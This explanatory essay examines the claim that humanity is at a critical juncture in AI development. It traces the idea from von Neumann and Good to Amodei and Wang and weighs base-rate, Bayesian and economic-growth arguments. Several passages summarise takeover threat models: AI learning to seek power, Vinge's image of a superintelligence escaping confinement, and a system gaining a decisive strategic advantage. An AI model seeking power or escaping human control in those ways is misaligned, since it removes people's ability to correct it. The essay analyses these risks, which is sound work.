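# Why some AI researchers think the world is at a critical juncture in AI development

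## What the claim says and where it comes from

Some AI researchers, heads of AI companies and philosophers believe that the world is at, or close to, a critical juncture in AI development, a fairly short period when choices affect the long-run future much more than they do at other times. They expect AI to overtake human abilities within years or decades, and they think what companies, governments and voters do around that time will determine much of what comes after. The belief is about seventy years old, and for most of that time only a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers held it. By 2026, people who run leading AI laboratories were stating it in public.

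### The claim as its holders put it in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. It describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The title comes from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks the heroine what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She says she would ask how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself.

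Amodei's worry begins with what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, works alone on tasks lasting days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He also calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In January he thought it might be only one or two years away, and saw a very strong chance of it within a few years. His reasons were that AI had improved steadily for about a decade as developers added computing power and training, and that AI already wrote much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of systems was speeding up work on the next.

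Amodei then imagines fifty million such geniuses appearing somewhere in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether they were hostile, whether terrorists could use their skills, whether a government or a company could use them to seize power, how they would affect jobs and wealth, and what else such rapid change might disrupt. Amodei thinks the odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully", but he warns that he may be wrong about the speed, the dangers, or both.

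Ten months later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a shorter timeframe. He wrote on X on 22 November that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) "is arriving" and that humanity's conduct over the next year will have "great consequence on what future world we live in". TheWrap printed long passages of the post in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

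Wang was responding to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it two days earlier. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Wang's reasoning starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to solve the hardest problems in an American school mathematics contest (Raj, *Superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). Wang took this to mean that models already had more raw intelligence than most engineering or office work demands, but lacked knowledge of particular fields, context and the practical means to act. Two years of work on those gaps gave them strong skills in coding,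 hacking and independent work. For Wang, the Riemann proof then showed how much raw intelligence models have. He reasons that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than such a proof (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026), so AI should soon be able to do it. The result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of that process if nobody limits it.

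The argument depends mostly on the step from proofs to research. A computer can check a proof as soon as it exists, but an experiment on a new AI system takes time and computing power before anyone learns whether the idea was good. Wang partly concedes this, listing "experimentation" among the remaining gaps, according to TheWrap.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, had recently given a similar deadline, warning that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Senator Bernie Sanders, who in September had co-sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, cited Hinton in support of a pause. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's post but noted that Wang never said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that a government should make it do so.

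### Four claims in one

What Amodei and Wang share is a bundle of four claims:

- AI will soon become far more capable than it is now.
- The stakes are very large.
- The outcome is open and depends on what people choose.
- A bad outcome would be hard to reverse.

People often accept or reject the bundle whole, though the claims come apart quite easily.

Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, rejects the claim about capability but accepts much of the rest. Common Dreams quotes Prescod-Weinstein as writing that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the risk lies with the "technofascists" who control the software. On this view, AI is already dangerous because existing systems are used for surveillance, propaganda and war.

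The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts the leap for a more general reason. He argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that runs from animals to people to machines. In his view, every intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and none can know more about the world than it has learned from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument only requires this progression to pass the human level at some point. His reply addresses Pinker's objection to the word "intelligence" but not his point about experiments, which Wang treats as a practical problem and Pinker as a limit in principle.

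Part of the disagreement is over how to define the milestones. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI well beyond that. But AI's abilities are uneven. In March 2026, the economist Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* that machines are already superintelligent because they calculate and recall far better than people and can now also read, reason and write software, even though people remain better at some things. He points out that humans took over the planet despite having worse short-term memories than chimpanzees. Amodei avoids both terms and lists the properties he has in mind, which at least makes his forecast possible to check.

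Someone can also expect very capable AI and doubt that it will change so much. OpenAI admits in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "not much about the world changed" when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to seem human, a milestone people had talked about for decades. This shows that a striking advance can have slow consequences. It is a limited precedent, though, because conversation is a much smaller task than doing all of science, and OpenAI itself still expects large effects.

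Those who think the stakes are very large usually have existential risk in mind, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. They also count the gains, and Amodei hopes for a century of scientific progress in a decade. He also describes an opposing view of the dangers, which he understands to be AI researcher Yann LeCun's, that a trained model will do what people ask and has no more source of murderous impulses than a robot vacuum cleaner has. Someone with this view could accept every forecast about capability and still see no existential risk from AI disobeying people. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta says it expects people to be using superintelligence within a few years, and the defining questions it sees are instead who will have access to it and what they will do with it.

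Two kinds of fatalist deny that the outcome is still open. Some think disaster is certain once anyone builds superintelligence. They usually argue that developers train AI to reach a wide variety of goals, that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and that a capable enough system will therefore learn to seek power everywhere, including over people. Amodei answers that this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof, and that models in practice turn out stranger and less single-minded than the theory assumes. He thinks the outcome depends a great deal on alignment, the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching. Other fatalists hold that the technology is coming whatever anyone does, and Amodei largely agrees. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company stops,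 others will carry on, and if the democracies stop, authoritarian states will carry on. He sees room for a modest delay, which democracies could gain by denying their rivals advanced chips. Wang calls the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy" and wrote in a follow-up, which ETV Bharat reproduces, that "this path is not inevitable". When Amodei says that choices matter, he means choices about how to build powerful AI. Wang seems to include the choice of whether to let it improve itself, though, as Fithian complained, he did not say what the alternative would be.

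The remaining part of the claim is that the outcome may be hard to reverse. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer change, or can change only with prohibitive difficulty. Extinction is the obvious example. Amodei gives a less obvious one, a dictatorship that runs on AI. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Machines would remove that check. But someone can believe that AI will transform the world, for better or worse depending on what people do, and still expect later generations to be able to correct the mistakes. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who has written at length on the subject, put separate odds on two related claims in an appendix to his series on the blog Cold Takes. If AI that can automate science arrives this century, he gives at least a 50% chance that this is the most important century for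 humanity, because humans as we know them will stop being the main force in world events. He gives at least a 25% chance that it is the most important century for all intelligent life in the galaxy, which would require values to become locked in for billions of years. He says these numbers are rough. Humans might lose their position permanently even under the weaker claim, so his estimates separate out only lock-in on a cosmic scale, not lock-in in general.

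### From von Neumann to Karnofsky

The claim grew out of two lines of thought that long had little to do with each other. People thinking about nuclear weapons asked whether a species with such powers could survive them, and people thinking about computers asked what would happen once a machine could design a better machine. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) names the resulting views. On the "time of perils" view, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will fall later if humanity gets through. On the "value lock-in" view, some coming technology will let whoever holds it impose their values on the future indefinitely. MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that ours is the most influential time ever.

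John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to develop both the atomic bomb and the computer, is an early figure in each line of thought. In 1955 he wrote in Fortune's *Can we survive technology* that the world was in "a rapidly maturing crisis", because technology had outgrown the space and the political units in which it had to operate. He thought banning particular technologies would not help, because the sciences behind them are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would work. His better-known remark is known second-hand. In the memorial article *John von Neumann*, his friend and colleague Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about accelerating progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The recollection is one sentence in a long tribute and does not mention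 thinking machines. A page later, Ulam notes that von Neumann had also thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, and had been wrong.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, brought machines into the claim. In his IBM lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. He thought the result would be either utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". So from the beginning, the claim about machines was that the outcome was open and depended on alignment.

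Six years later, Good set out the argument in the form people still quote. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, a rapid and accelerating rise in AI capability driven by AI doing the research. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first steps of the argument follow from the definition, but the explosion does not. A machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly or take a long time to do it, and then there may be no explosion.

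*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by stating that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. Most people now draw nearly the opposite lesson from Good's work. He guessed that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, which describes today's systems well. He also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built before 2000, but it was not.

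Meanwhile, the line of argument that began with the bomb continued without reference to AI. Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, wrote in 1984 that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history," which gave the idea its name. The hinge of history hypothesis, as philosophers now call it, is the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. Parfit reasoned that people would soon have the power to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors, and that if they survived this period, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk he added that humans may be the only intelligent beings in the observable universe, so a failure here could leave it with no civilisation. Parfit drew attention to how much could be lost, but as MacAskill observes,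 he asserted the hinge claim in his books and hardly argued for it.

Carl Sagan, the astronomer whose film Amodei used for his opening, described a dangerous passage that a species either survives or does not. In a commentary for the tenth anniversary of his television series *Cosmos*, transcribed on the web page *Our Technological Adolescence*, he spoke of a "difficult passage" in which the same rockets and computers could destroy people or carry them to the planets. He was thinking of some 50,000 nuclear weapons. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan (1994) noted that humans gained the power to wipe themselves out and the power to leave the Earth within the same few centuries of a 4.5-billion-year history. He put the chance that a random moment would fall in that interval at less than one in ten million. "Our leverage on the future is high just now", he wrote. The probability measures only how short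 the interval is, and whether the leverage is real depends on what people can do during that time.

Building on Good's idea, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also did not expect it to stay confined. He compared it to a person locked in their own house by jailers who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out.

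Vinge also argued that no one would halt development, because every advance in automation gives such an economic or military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. But people start the process, and "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", which could still influence its course even if no one can stop it. Amodei took a very similar position in 2026, that the technology will arrive regardless and that its character is up to us.

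The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied the argument that the outcome would be permanent. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the prospect possibly "the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced" and probably the last. On the view MacAskill ascribes to them, an AI repeatedly improves its own intelligence, with each gain helping it make the next, and surpasses all of humanity combined within perhaps days or weeks. The first system to do so might well get what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, and its goals would then determine the use of every resource in reach, on Earth and beyond. If people had aligned it with their preferences, those preferences would last; otherwise, nobody would be able to try again. This argument added a mechanism for lock-in to earlier warnings of danger, but the mechanism depends heavily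 on speed, since a slow rise would give rivals time to catch up and people time to notice mistakes.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defended the idea of a time of perils at book length in *The Precipice* (2020), whereas Sagan and Parfit had given it a few paragraphs. The distinctive claim is that the risk will eventually fall. If it stayed high for ever, humanity would probably have no long future to protect, and surviving this century would be worth much less.

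In 2021, Karnofsky joined the two lines of argument in *The "most important century" blog post series*. He argued that the 21st century may be the most important ever because of AI that automates scientific and technological work. For most of history, more resources meant more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas produced more resources. That loop broke when families stopped growing with wealth, but AI could restore it by supplying the ideas directly. The distant future that Parfit had imagined could then begin within decades. In a short introduction, *The Most Important Century*, Karnofsky calls this humanity's "last chance to shape" the transition. He says he does not know whether the result would be good or bad, or what to do about it, and asks readers for vigilance and "robustly good actions".

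The period described as critical has become shorter over time. Parfit spoke of centuries, Karnofsky of one century, Amodei of a few years and Wang of one year. We would see this pattern if a critical event were approaching, but also if people habitually attached the same urgency to whatever is new, as the missed date in Good's paper may suggest. These people also know one another's work. Karnofsky names Amodei, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who shaped his thinking, and he now works at Amodei's company, Anthropic, according to Greenberg's podcast page *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. Agreement between Karnofsky and Amodei should therefore count for less than agreement between two people who reached the same view separately.

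### What evidence bears on each part

The claim about capability is the easiest to test. Researchers can measure the length of tasks AI can complete without help and how much AI speeds up AI research. They can also ask experts to predict when AI will reach certain capabilities, then check those predictions later.

Nobody can measure the stakes of an event that has not happened. The nearest substitutes are economic history and growth models. Economic history shows how sharply the pace of growth has changed before, and economists can use the models to work out what would follow if machines produced ideas as well as goods. Experts also estimate the probability of catastrophe. Cases in which people have already lost control of an AI system, in tests or outside them, show whether the dangers that Good and Vinge described have begun to appear on a small scale.

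Those same cases are also evidence on whether the outcome is open, which depends partly on whether developers can fix the problems they find. The record of attempts to slow AI down is relevant too, because if companies and governments have tried and failed, the range of choices is narrower than Wang hopes. The evidence on how hard the outcome would be to reverse is mostly theory and analogy. The analogies are to technologies and regimes that lasted long after people had reason to get rid of them, and to others that looked permanent but collapsed.

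Two kinds of evidence apply to the claim as a whole. Philosophers such as MacAskill ask how likely any given generation is to be the decisive one, before considering evidence about AI. Historians can count the earlier generations that believed they were decisive.

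## Is it credible that our own time is so unusual?

Nearly everyone who ever lives must live at some time other than the most important one, which is a reason to doubt the hinge of history hypothesis even before considering AI. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, Freddie deBoer makes this argument against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks he is living through the most important period in human history. Our species is about 300,000 years old, so a life of 100 years covers roughly 0.03% of its existence. (deBoer writes 0.33%, an error that understates his case.) He sees no good reason to assume that this short period is special, and he distrusts the assumption because people tend to overrate their own time.

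MacAskill stated the same doubt precisely enough for others to debate it. He was writing for people who want to do as much good as they can over the very long run and must decide whether to spend their money now or invest it for their successors. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so spending it now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities. MacAskill therefore defines how influential a time is as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. He counts recruiting more altruists as investment, along with buying shares.

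On this definition, influence depends on knowledge as well as opportunity. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole human future but had no way of knowing it, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential. He tests the version of the hinge hypothesis in which we are among the most influential people, say the top million, out of an astronomical number who will ever live.

### The base-rate argument

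MacAskill starts with a prior, the probability to give a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. He sets it using Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. A random Scot has a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland, and MacAskill treats influence the same way. If humanity settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people might be yet to live. The chance of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it would still be one in a hundred million.

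A tiny prior does not rule a claim out. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about 1 in 10<sup>68</sup>, yet people rightly believe the order they see. But if the cards come out in perfect sequence, a better explanation is that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill finds the hinge claim "fishy" in the same way, and thinks the better explanation is that our reasoning has gone wrong. Present events are more vivid to us than past or future ones, and people who want more work on extinction risk (he includes himself) have a motive to find the risk high.

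Bayes' rule shows how much evidence it would take to overcome such a prior:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an earlier version of the argument, the forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), MacAskill counted centuries instead of people and took one in a million as a rough prior, which is odds of 1 to 999,999. Raising that to a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, requires a Bayes factor of about 110,000. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. But if the prior is one in twenty, or odds of 1 to 19, a Bayes factor of about 2 is enough, which is less than that one trial provides.

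MacAskill also estimated how strong the evidence is. He supposed that people at the hinge would certainly see signs of it, and that in perhaps one of the past hundred centuries people would have seen equally impressive signs without being at the hinge. That makes the Bayes factor 100. He thought this was generous to the hinge claim, since the times of the early Christians, the Reformation and the two world wars are all candidates for centuries with such misleading signs. If there were ten such centuries in the hundred, the factor would be only 10. His own probability that this is the most influential century was between 0.1% and 1%, a range he described as "very made-up and very unstable".

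This estimate treats all the evidence as a general impression that the times are momentous. More specific evidence could count for much more if it rarely appears at times that only seem to be hinges. MacAskill wrote in 2020 that the case for a hinge consisted of informal arguments that used no data and mostly did not extrapolate trends. That is less true now that researchers measure what AI can do and how quickly it improves.

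### Should early times get more weight?

The base-rate argument depends mostly on its prior, the probability assigned before considering the evidence, and Toby Ord challenged that prior in a reply to MacAskill's 2019 post. Ord pointed out that some pivotal events can happen only once. Extinction or a permanent lock-in of values in one century prevents either from happening in a later one. The probability that such an event first occurs in a given century should therefore fall as we look further ahead, instead of staying level for millions of centuries.

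Ord estimated this chance using Laplace's law of succession, a rule for events that have never happened. After *n* periods without the event, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(*n* + 2). Ord prefers a variant that gives 1/(2*n* + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000, or one in 4,000 with the variant. Ord then argued for counting lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to about 5%, or 2.5% with the variant.

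MacAskill replied that he felt "a rabbit is being pulled out of a hat". By the same rule, he said, the first human should have assumed a 50% chance of being the strongest person who would ever live, even while expecting billions of successors. The answer also depends on the starting point, which could be the first mammals or the first computers. And the probabilities can add up to less than 100%. If only three people will ever live, one of them must be the most influential, but the rule gives only a 75% chance that one of them is.

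Ord answered that he would not use Laplace's rule for strength or beauty, where an early winner does not prevent a later one. He also objected that MacAskill's prior implied almost no chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century, whatever the world looked like. But he conceded, as a problem for his own prior, that Laplace's rule gave humanity only about one chance in 2,001 of getting through its first 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event.

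MacAskill's prior is for the claim that we are among the most influential people ever, while Ord's is for the claim that a pivotal event happens this century. Amodei and Wang are mainly making the second kind of claim, so Ord's prior is closer to their argument. But they also claim that people can affect the event, which Ord's prior doesn't cover.

Carl Shulman, another researcher who replied to the post, gave two further reasons to favour early times. When the population is small, each person has a larger share of the total influence, and as history goes on, it becomes more likely that someone has already settled the outcome. These reasons favour our time over the far future, but they favour earlier times even more. Shulman thought 1960 might well have been a better time than 2019 for one more person to start reducing long-run risks.

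### Mogensen's reply

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's hypothesis is different from Parfit's. Parfit's hinge was a time when human survival is in doubt, whereas MacAskill's version includes the assumption that humanity survives and spreads through the galaxy. If we knew that version to be true, we would know that extinction was not coming and would have no reason to work against it.

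The argument could instead claim only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of early extinction. Mogensen shows that this weaker claim does not support the tiny prior. Let *N* be the number of present and future people, in millions. The chance of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over all possible futures, not 1 divided by the average of *N*. The average of 1/*N* depends mostly on futures with few people, even though futures with huge populations dominate the average of *N*. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least one in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion. The effect is clearer for whole generations, since a 10% chance of being the last generation means at least a 10% chance of being the most influential one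 left.

Mogensen's correction supports only part of the hinge claim. It makes it easier to believe that we are in great danger, but gives much less support to the belief that we are the founders of a civilisation lasting billions of years. The extra probability comes from short futures, as a reply to MacAskill's post had already noted about Ord's prior. If the future is long, the chance that we are its most influential people is as small as before, unless there is an independent reason to think that influence comes early.

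MacAskill also argues, without relying on priors, that people's influence has grown through history and should go on growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could raise storms and that piles of straw produced mice. That person knew of almost none of the threats to human survival and could have done nothing about them. Most people at the time also held moral views that we now reject. We would rather they had passed their resources on to us. MacAskill says much the same of 1970, when nobody had yet described nuclear winter. He concludes that our descendants will probably be more influential than we are, because they should know more.

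The recent part of this history is questionable. Shulman pointed out that Turing, von Neumann and Good had discussed the possibility of very powerful AI by the 1960s, and that many early 20th-century scientists feared engineered plagues. MacAskill agreed that his claim about what people could have known was "at least too strong, and probably just wrong".

Mogensen finds deeper problems in the definition. MacAskill says that we should calculate expected good with our own probabilities. But then the ignorance of people in 1600 made them less likely to choose well without reducing the good they *could* have done. Mogensen suggests instead measuring what they would have achieved if they had tried to do the most good, using their beliefs to predict what they would have chosen and ours to estimate how much good it would have done. He sees no similar fix for the distinction between spending and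 investing. Recruiting altruists counts as investing, yet MacAskill seems to count using a religious institution to shape values for centuries as spending. If investing means giving up a benefit now for one in the distant future, then all work for the distant future is investing, and there is nothing left to compare it with.

Even a clear trend would not settle MacAskill's practical question of whether to spend now or invest for later. That choice depends on how much more good one would do than the other. If the good that people can do in each way has risen at the same rate, the rise is no reason to wait. Lock-in would also break the trend, because later generations might know far more than we do and still be able to change much less.

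### An unusual century, even without AI

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, accepts that the burden of proof is on people like him but tries to show it is lighter than it looks. He puts the probability that no other century matters more than ours at 15–30%, depending on how strictly the claim is defined. If our future is about as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all. If it lasts for billions of years, the prior probability that ours is the most important falls below one in ten million.

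But most of those centuries are poor candidates. Karnofsky thinks it reasonable to give a 10% chance that humanity launches a stable galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 10,000 years, or about one in a thousand per century. He admits that one in a thousand is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate for this century.

Economic growth leads to a similar figure. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all of earlier history, and this pace cannot last long. If the economy grew by only 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world total for every atom in the galaxy. MacAskill regards rapid growth as the best argument that our time is unusually influential. People are more likely to discover the most important inventions when technology is changing fast, so he allows that someone might give at least a 10% chance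 to the most influential time falling within our stretch of 10,000 years. The argument gives reason to think this era is unusual, but no reason to favor our century over the others in it, so spreading the 10% evenly over a hundred centuries again gives each a chance of one in a thousand.

To narrow it down, Karnofsky turns to how young AI is. He cites a report by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he then co-led, which tried to forecast AGI from little more than how long people had been working on it, how much effort they had made and their lack of success so far. Its method resembles Laplace's rule. If people had been trying for thousands of years without success, they would probably fail in the next few decades too. But the field began in 1956, so the coming decades will contain a large share of all the effort ever made. The report put the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20%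 by 2100. A separate argument is needed to show that AGI's arrival would make this the most important century.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule of thumb that would reliably mislead the people who do live in the most important century. This is a fair objection to dismissing the claim outright, but a weaker one to giving it a low prior probability, because even a correct base rate misleads the few people who experience a rare event.

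The table applies Bayes' rule to the main priors in the dispute. The claims behind these priors differ, so the table compares only how much evidence each one requires.

| Prior | Where it comes from | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% | Probability after evidence with a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | 11 million | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1 million | MacAskill's 2019 post, counting centuries | 110,000 | 0.01% |
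| 1 in 1,000 | Karnofsky, for a century that launches a galactic civilisation | 110 | 9% |
| 1 in 40 | Ord's preferred rule, counting lives | 4.3 | 72% |
| 1 in 20 | Laplace's rule, counting lives | 2.1 | 84% |

With the same evidence, one person can reasonably be nearly certain and another nearly dismissive. Karnofsky's figure seems the most defensible starting point for the claim about centuries, because two separate arguments lead to it and neither relies on a contested rule about random draws. Someone who starts from that figure needs strong but attainable evidence to accept the claim.

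### The time of perils

Many people who believe we live at a hinge of history expect the risk of extinction to fall sharply once the time of perils is over. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad shows how much depends on that drop.

He starts with a simple model, which he credits to Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. A civilisation that survives this century can then expect a total value of *v*/*r*, or five centuries' worth if the risk is 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so the cut is worth *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which equals *f* × *v*. The *r* cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but a shorter future to save. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one more century of human life, whether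 the risk was 20% or 2%.

Assuming that later centuries are better than ours raises the value of reducing risk only a little. Suppose the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed. At 20% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. A sharp fall in later risk matters far more. If the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that, the same cut is worth 160 times the value of the present century. But if the later risk is 1%, the cut is worth only 1.6 times that value, and if the 20% risk lasts for fifty centuries, it is worth about a tenth of that value. Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to try hard to survive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better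 to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting existential risk to fall too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details of how. Greater unity among nations would help, since a government that cared about all of humanity would put more weight on human survival. But India and China each hold more than 15% of the world's people, so for them that weight could rise less than sevenfold, and risk needs to fall by much more than that. In a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk dwindles. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments, but the danger in the model comes from consumption, while those who fear extinction mostly blame new technology. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at one in 10,000, compared with one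 in six for existential risk as a whole, and a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

AI might end the perils itself, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single system able to manage every other risk. This possibility matters most here, but Thorstad leaves it out, saying only that the question is too large for his paper. His critique is therefore stronger against the older version of the time of perils, which concerns bombs and engineered plagues, than against the version built on AI. Anyone who relies on the AI version still has to explain why such a system would keep the risk low for a very long time, and why people should want to live under it.

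The model also gives no reason to oppose caution for the sake of people alive today. Thorstad allows that some measures may be justified by their benefits to the present generation alone. Most people would consider a 20% chance of extinction this century reason enough for caution. Thorstad disputes the astronomical value that some philosophers place on reducing that risk. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended the model to risks that vary over time and to efforts whose effects fade at different rates, so that others can test which assumptions make the value large.

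### MacAskill's change of emphasis

In the interview *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), MacAskill called the hinge hypothesis "a very extraordinary claim". At the time, AI stood out to him as a pivotal technology a little less than it had before. By 2025 he thought humanity was entering one of the most critical periods in its history. A new 80,000 Hours interview with him has a chapter headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

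His practical advice also changed. In 2020 he argued that altruists should generally invest and leave the spending to wiser successors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which he wrote with Fin Moorhouse in 2025, warns that an intelligence explosion would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Some safeguards, such as agreements to share power after AGI, would be feasible only if people worked on them beforehand, so waiting to learn more could mean losing the chance to put them in place.

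MacAskill could change his mind in this way and still accept the base-rate argument. Someone who started in his old range of 0.1% to 1% would need evidence with a Bayes factor of roughly 100 to 1,000 to reach even odds. The chapter heading suggests that faster progress in AI was a large part of why he changed his mind. Judging whether that progress is strong enough evidence requires facts about AI that can't be derived from a prior.

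How much evidence to demand also depends on the claim and on what people would do if they believed it. Even in 2019, MacAskill thought that a 0.1% chance that the hinge hypothesis was true might justify spending significant resources as if it were. Most of the decisions that Amodei and Wang have in mind can be justified by a weaker claim than the hinge hypothesis. A government deciding whether to regulate AI this year needs to know how soon AI could become dangerous and whether acting later would still work, not whether someone in the year 5000 will have more influence over the future.

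## What economic history and growth models imply

Economic growth has sped up sharply at least twice in human history, and some economists think AI could speed it up again. The pace would matter a great deal because people usually correct mistakes by noticing them and trying something else, and a world that changed ten times faster would give them a tenth of the time. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first machine that could design a better one, but economists have since worked out other conditions that it would require.

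### The long record of growth

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson divided history into three eras by how long the economy took to double. The doubling time was about 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, then fell to about 900 years with the spread of farming and about 15 years with the Industrial Revolution. A third change of similar size would cut it to between three weeks and three months, though two past changes are weak evidence for predicting a third.

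In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Michael Kremer (1993) tried to explain the whole record of growth with a single cause, the feedback loop between population and ideas that Karnofsky later built on. As Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Kremer found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the past million years. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many fit into 2,000 years. Population growth left this curve in the second half of the twentieth century, as birth rates fell.

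History may not have followed such a curve. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a Second Thoughts blog post on AI's long-run effects, uses a graph of world output over two millennia as evidence of continuous acceleration. A reader replied that on a logarithmic scale the same graph looks like a series of straight lines, with steady exponential growth since 1950. If the reader is right, growth accelerated on a few occasions for particular reasons, and would need a new reason to accelerate again.

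The early figures are too weak to show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a series of jumps, as Ben Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Historians infer the world's population in 5000 BC from traces of settlement and guesses about how many people the land could feed, then estimate output by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. The two big changes are not in doubt, and they show that growth can become many times faster than people at the time had ever known. But anyone who expects a third change still needs a cause for it, and the proposed cause is that AI will do the research.

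### How AI could restart the loop

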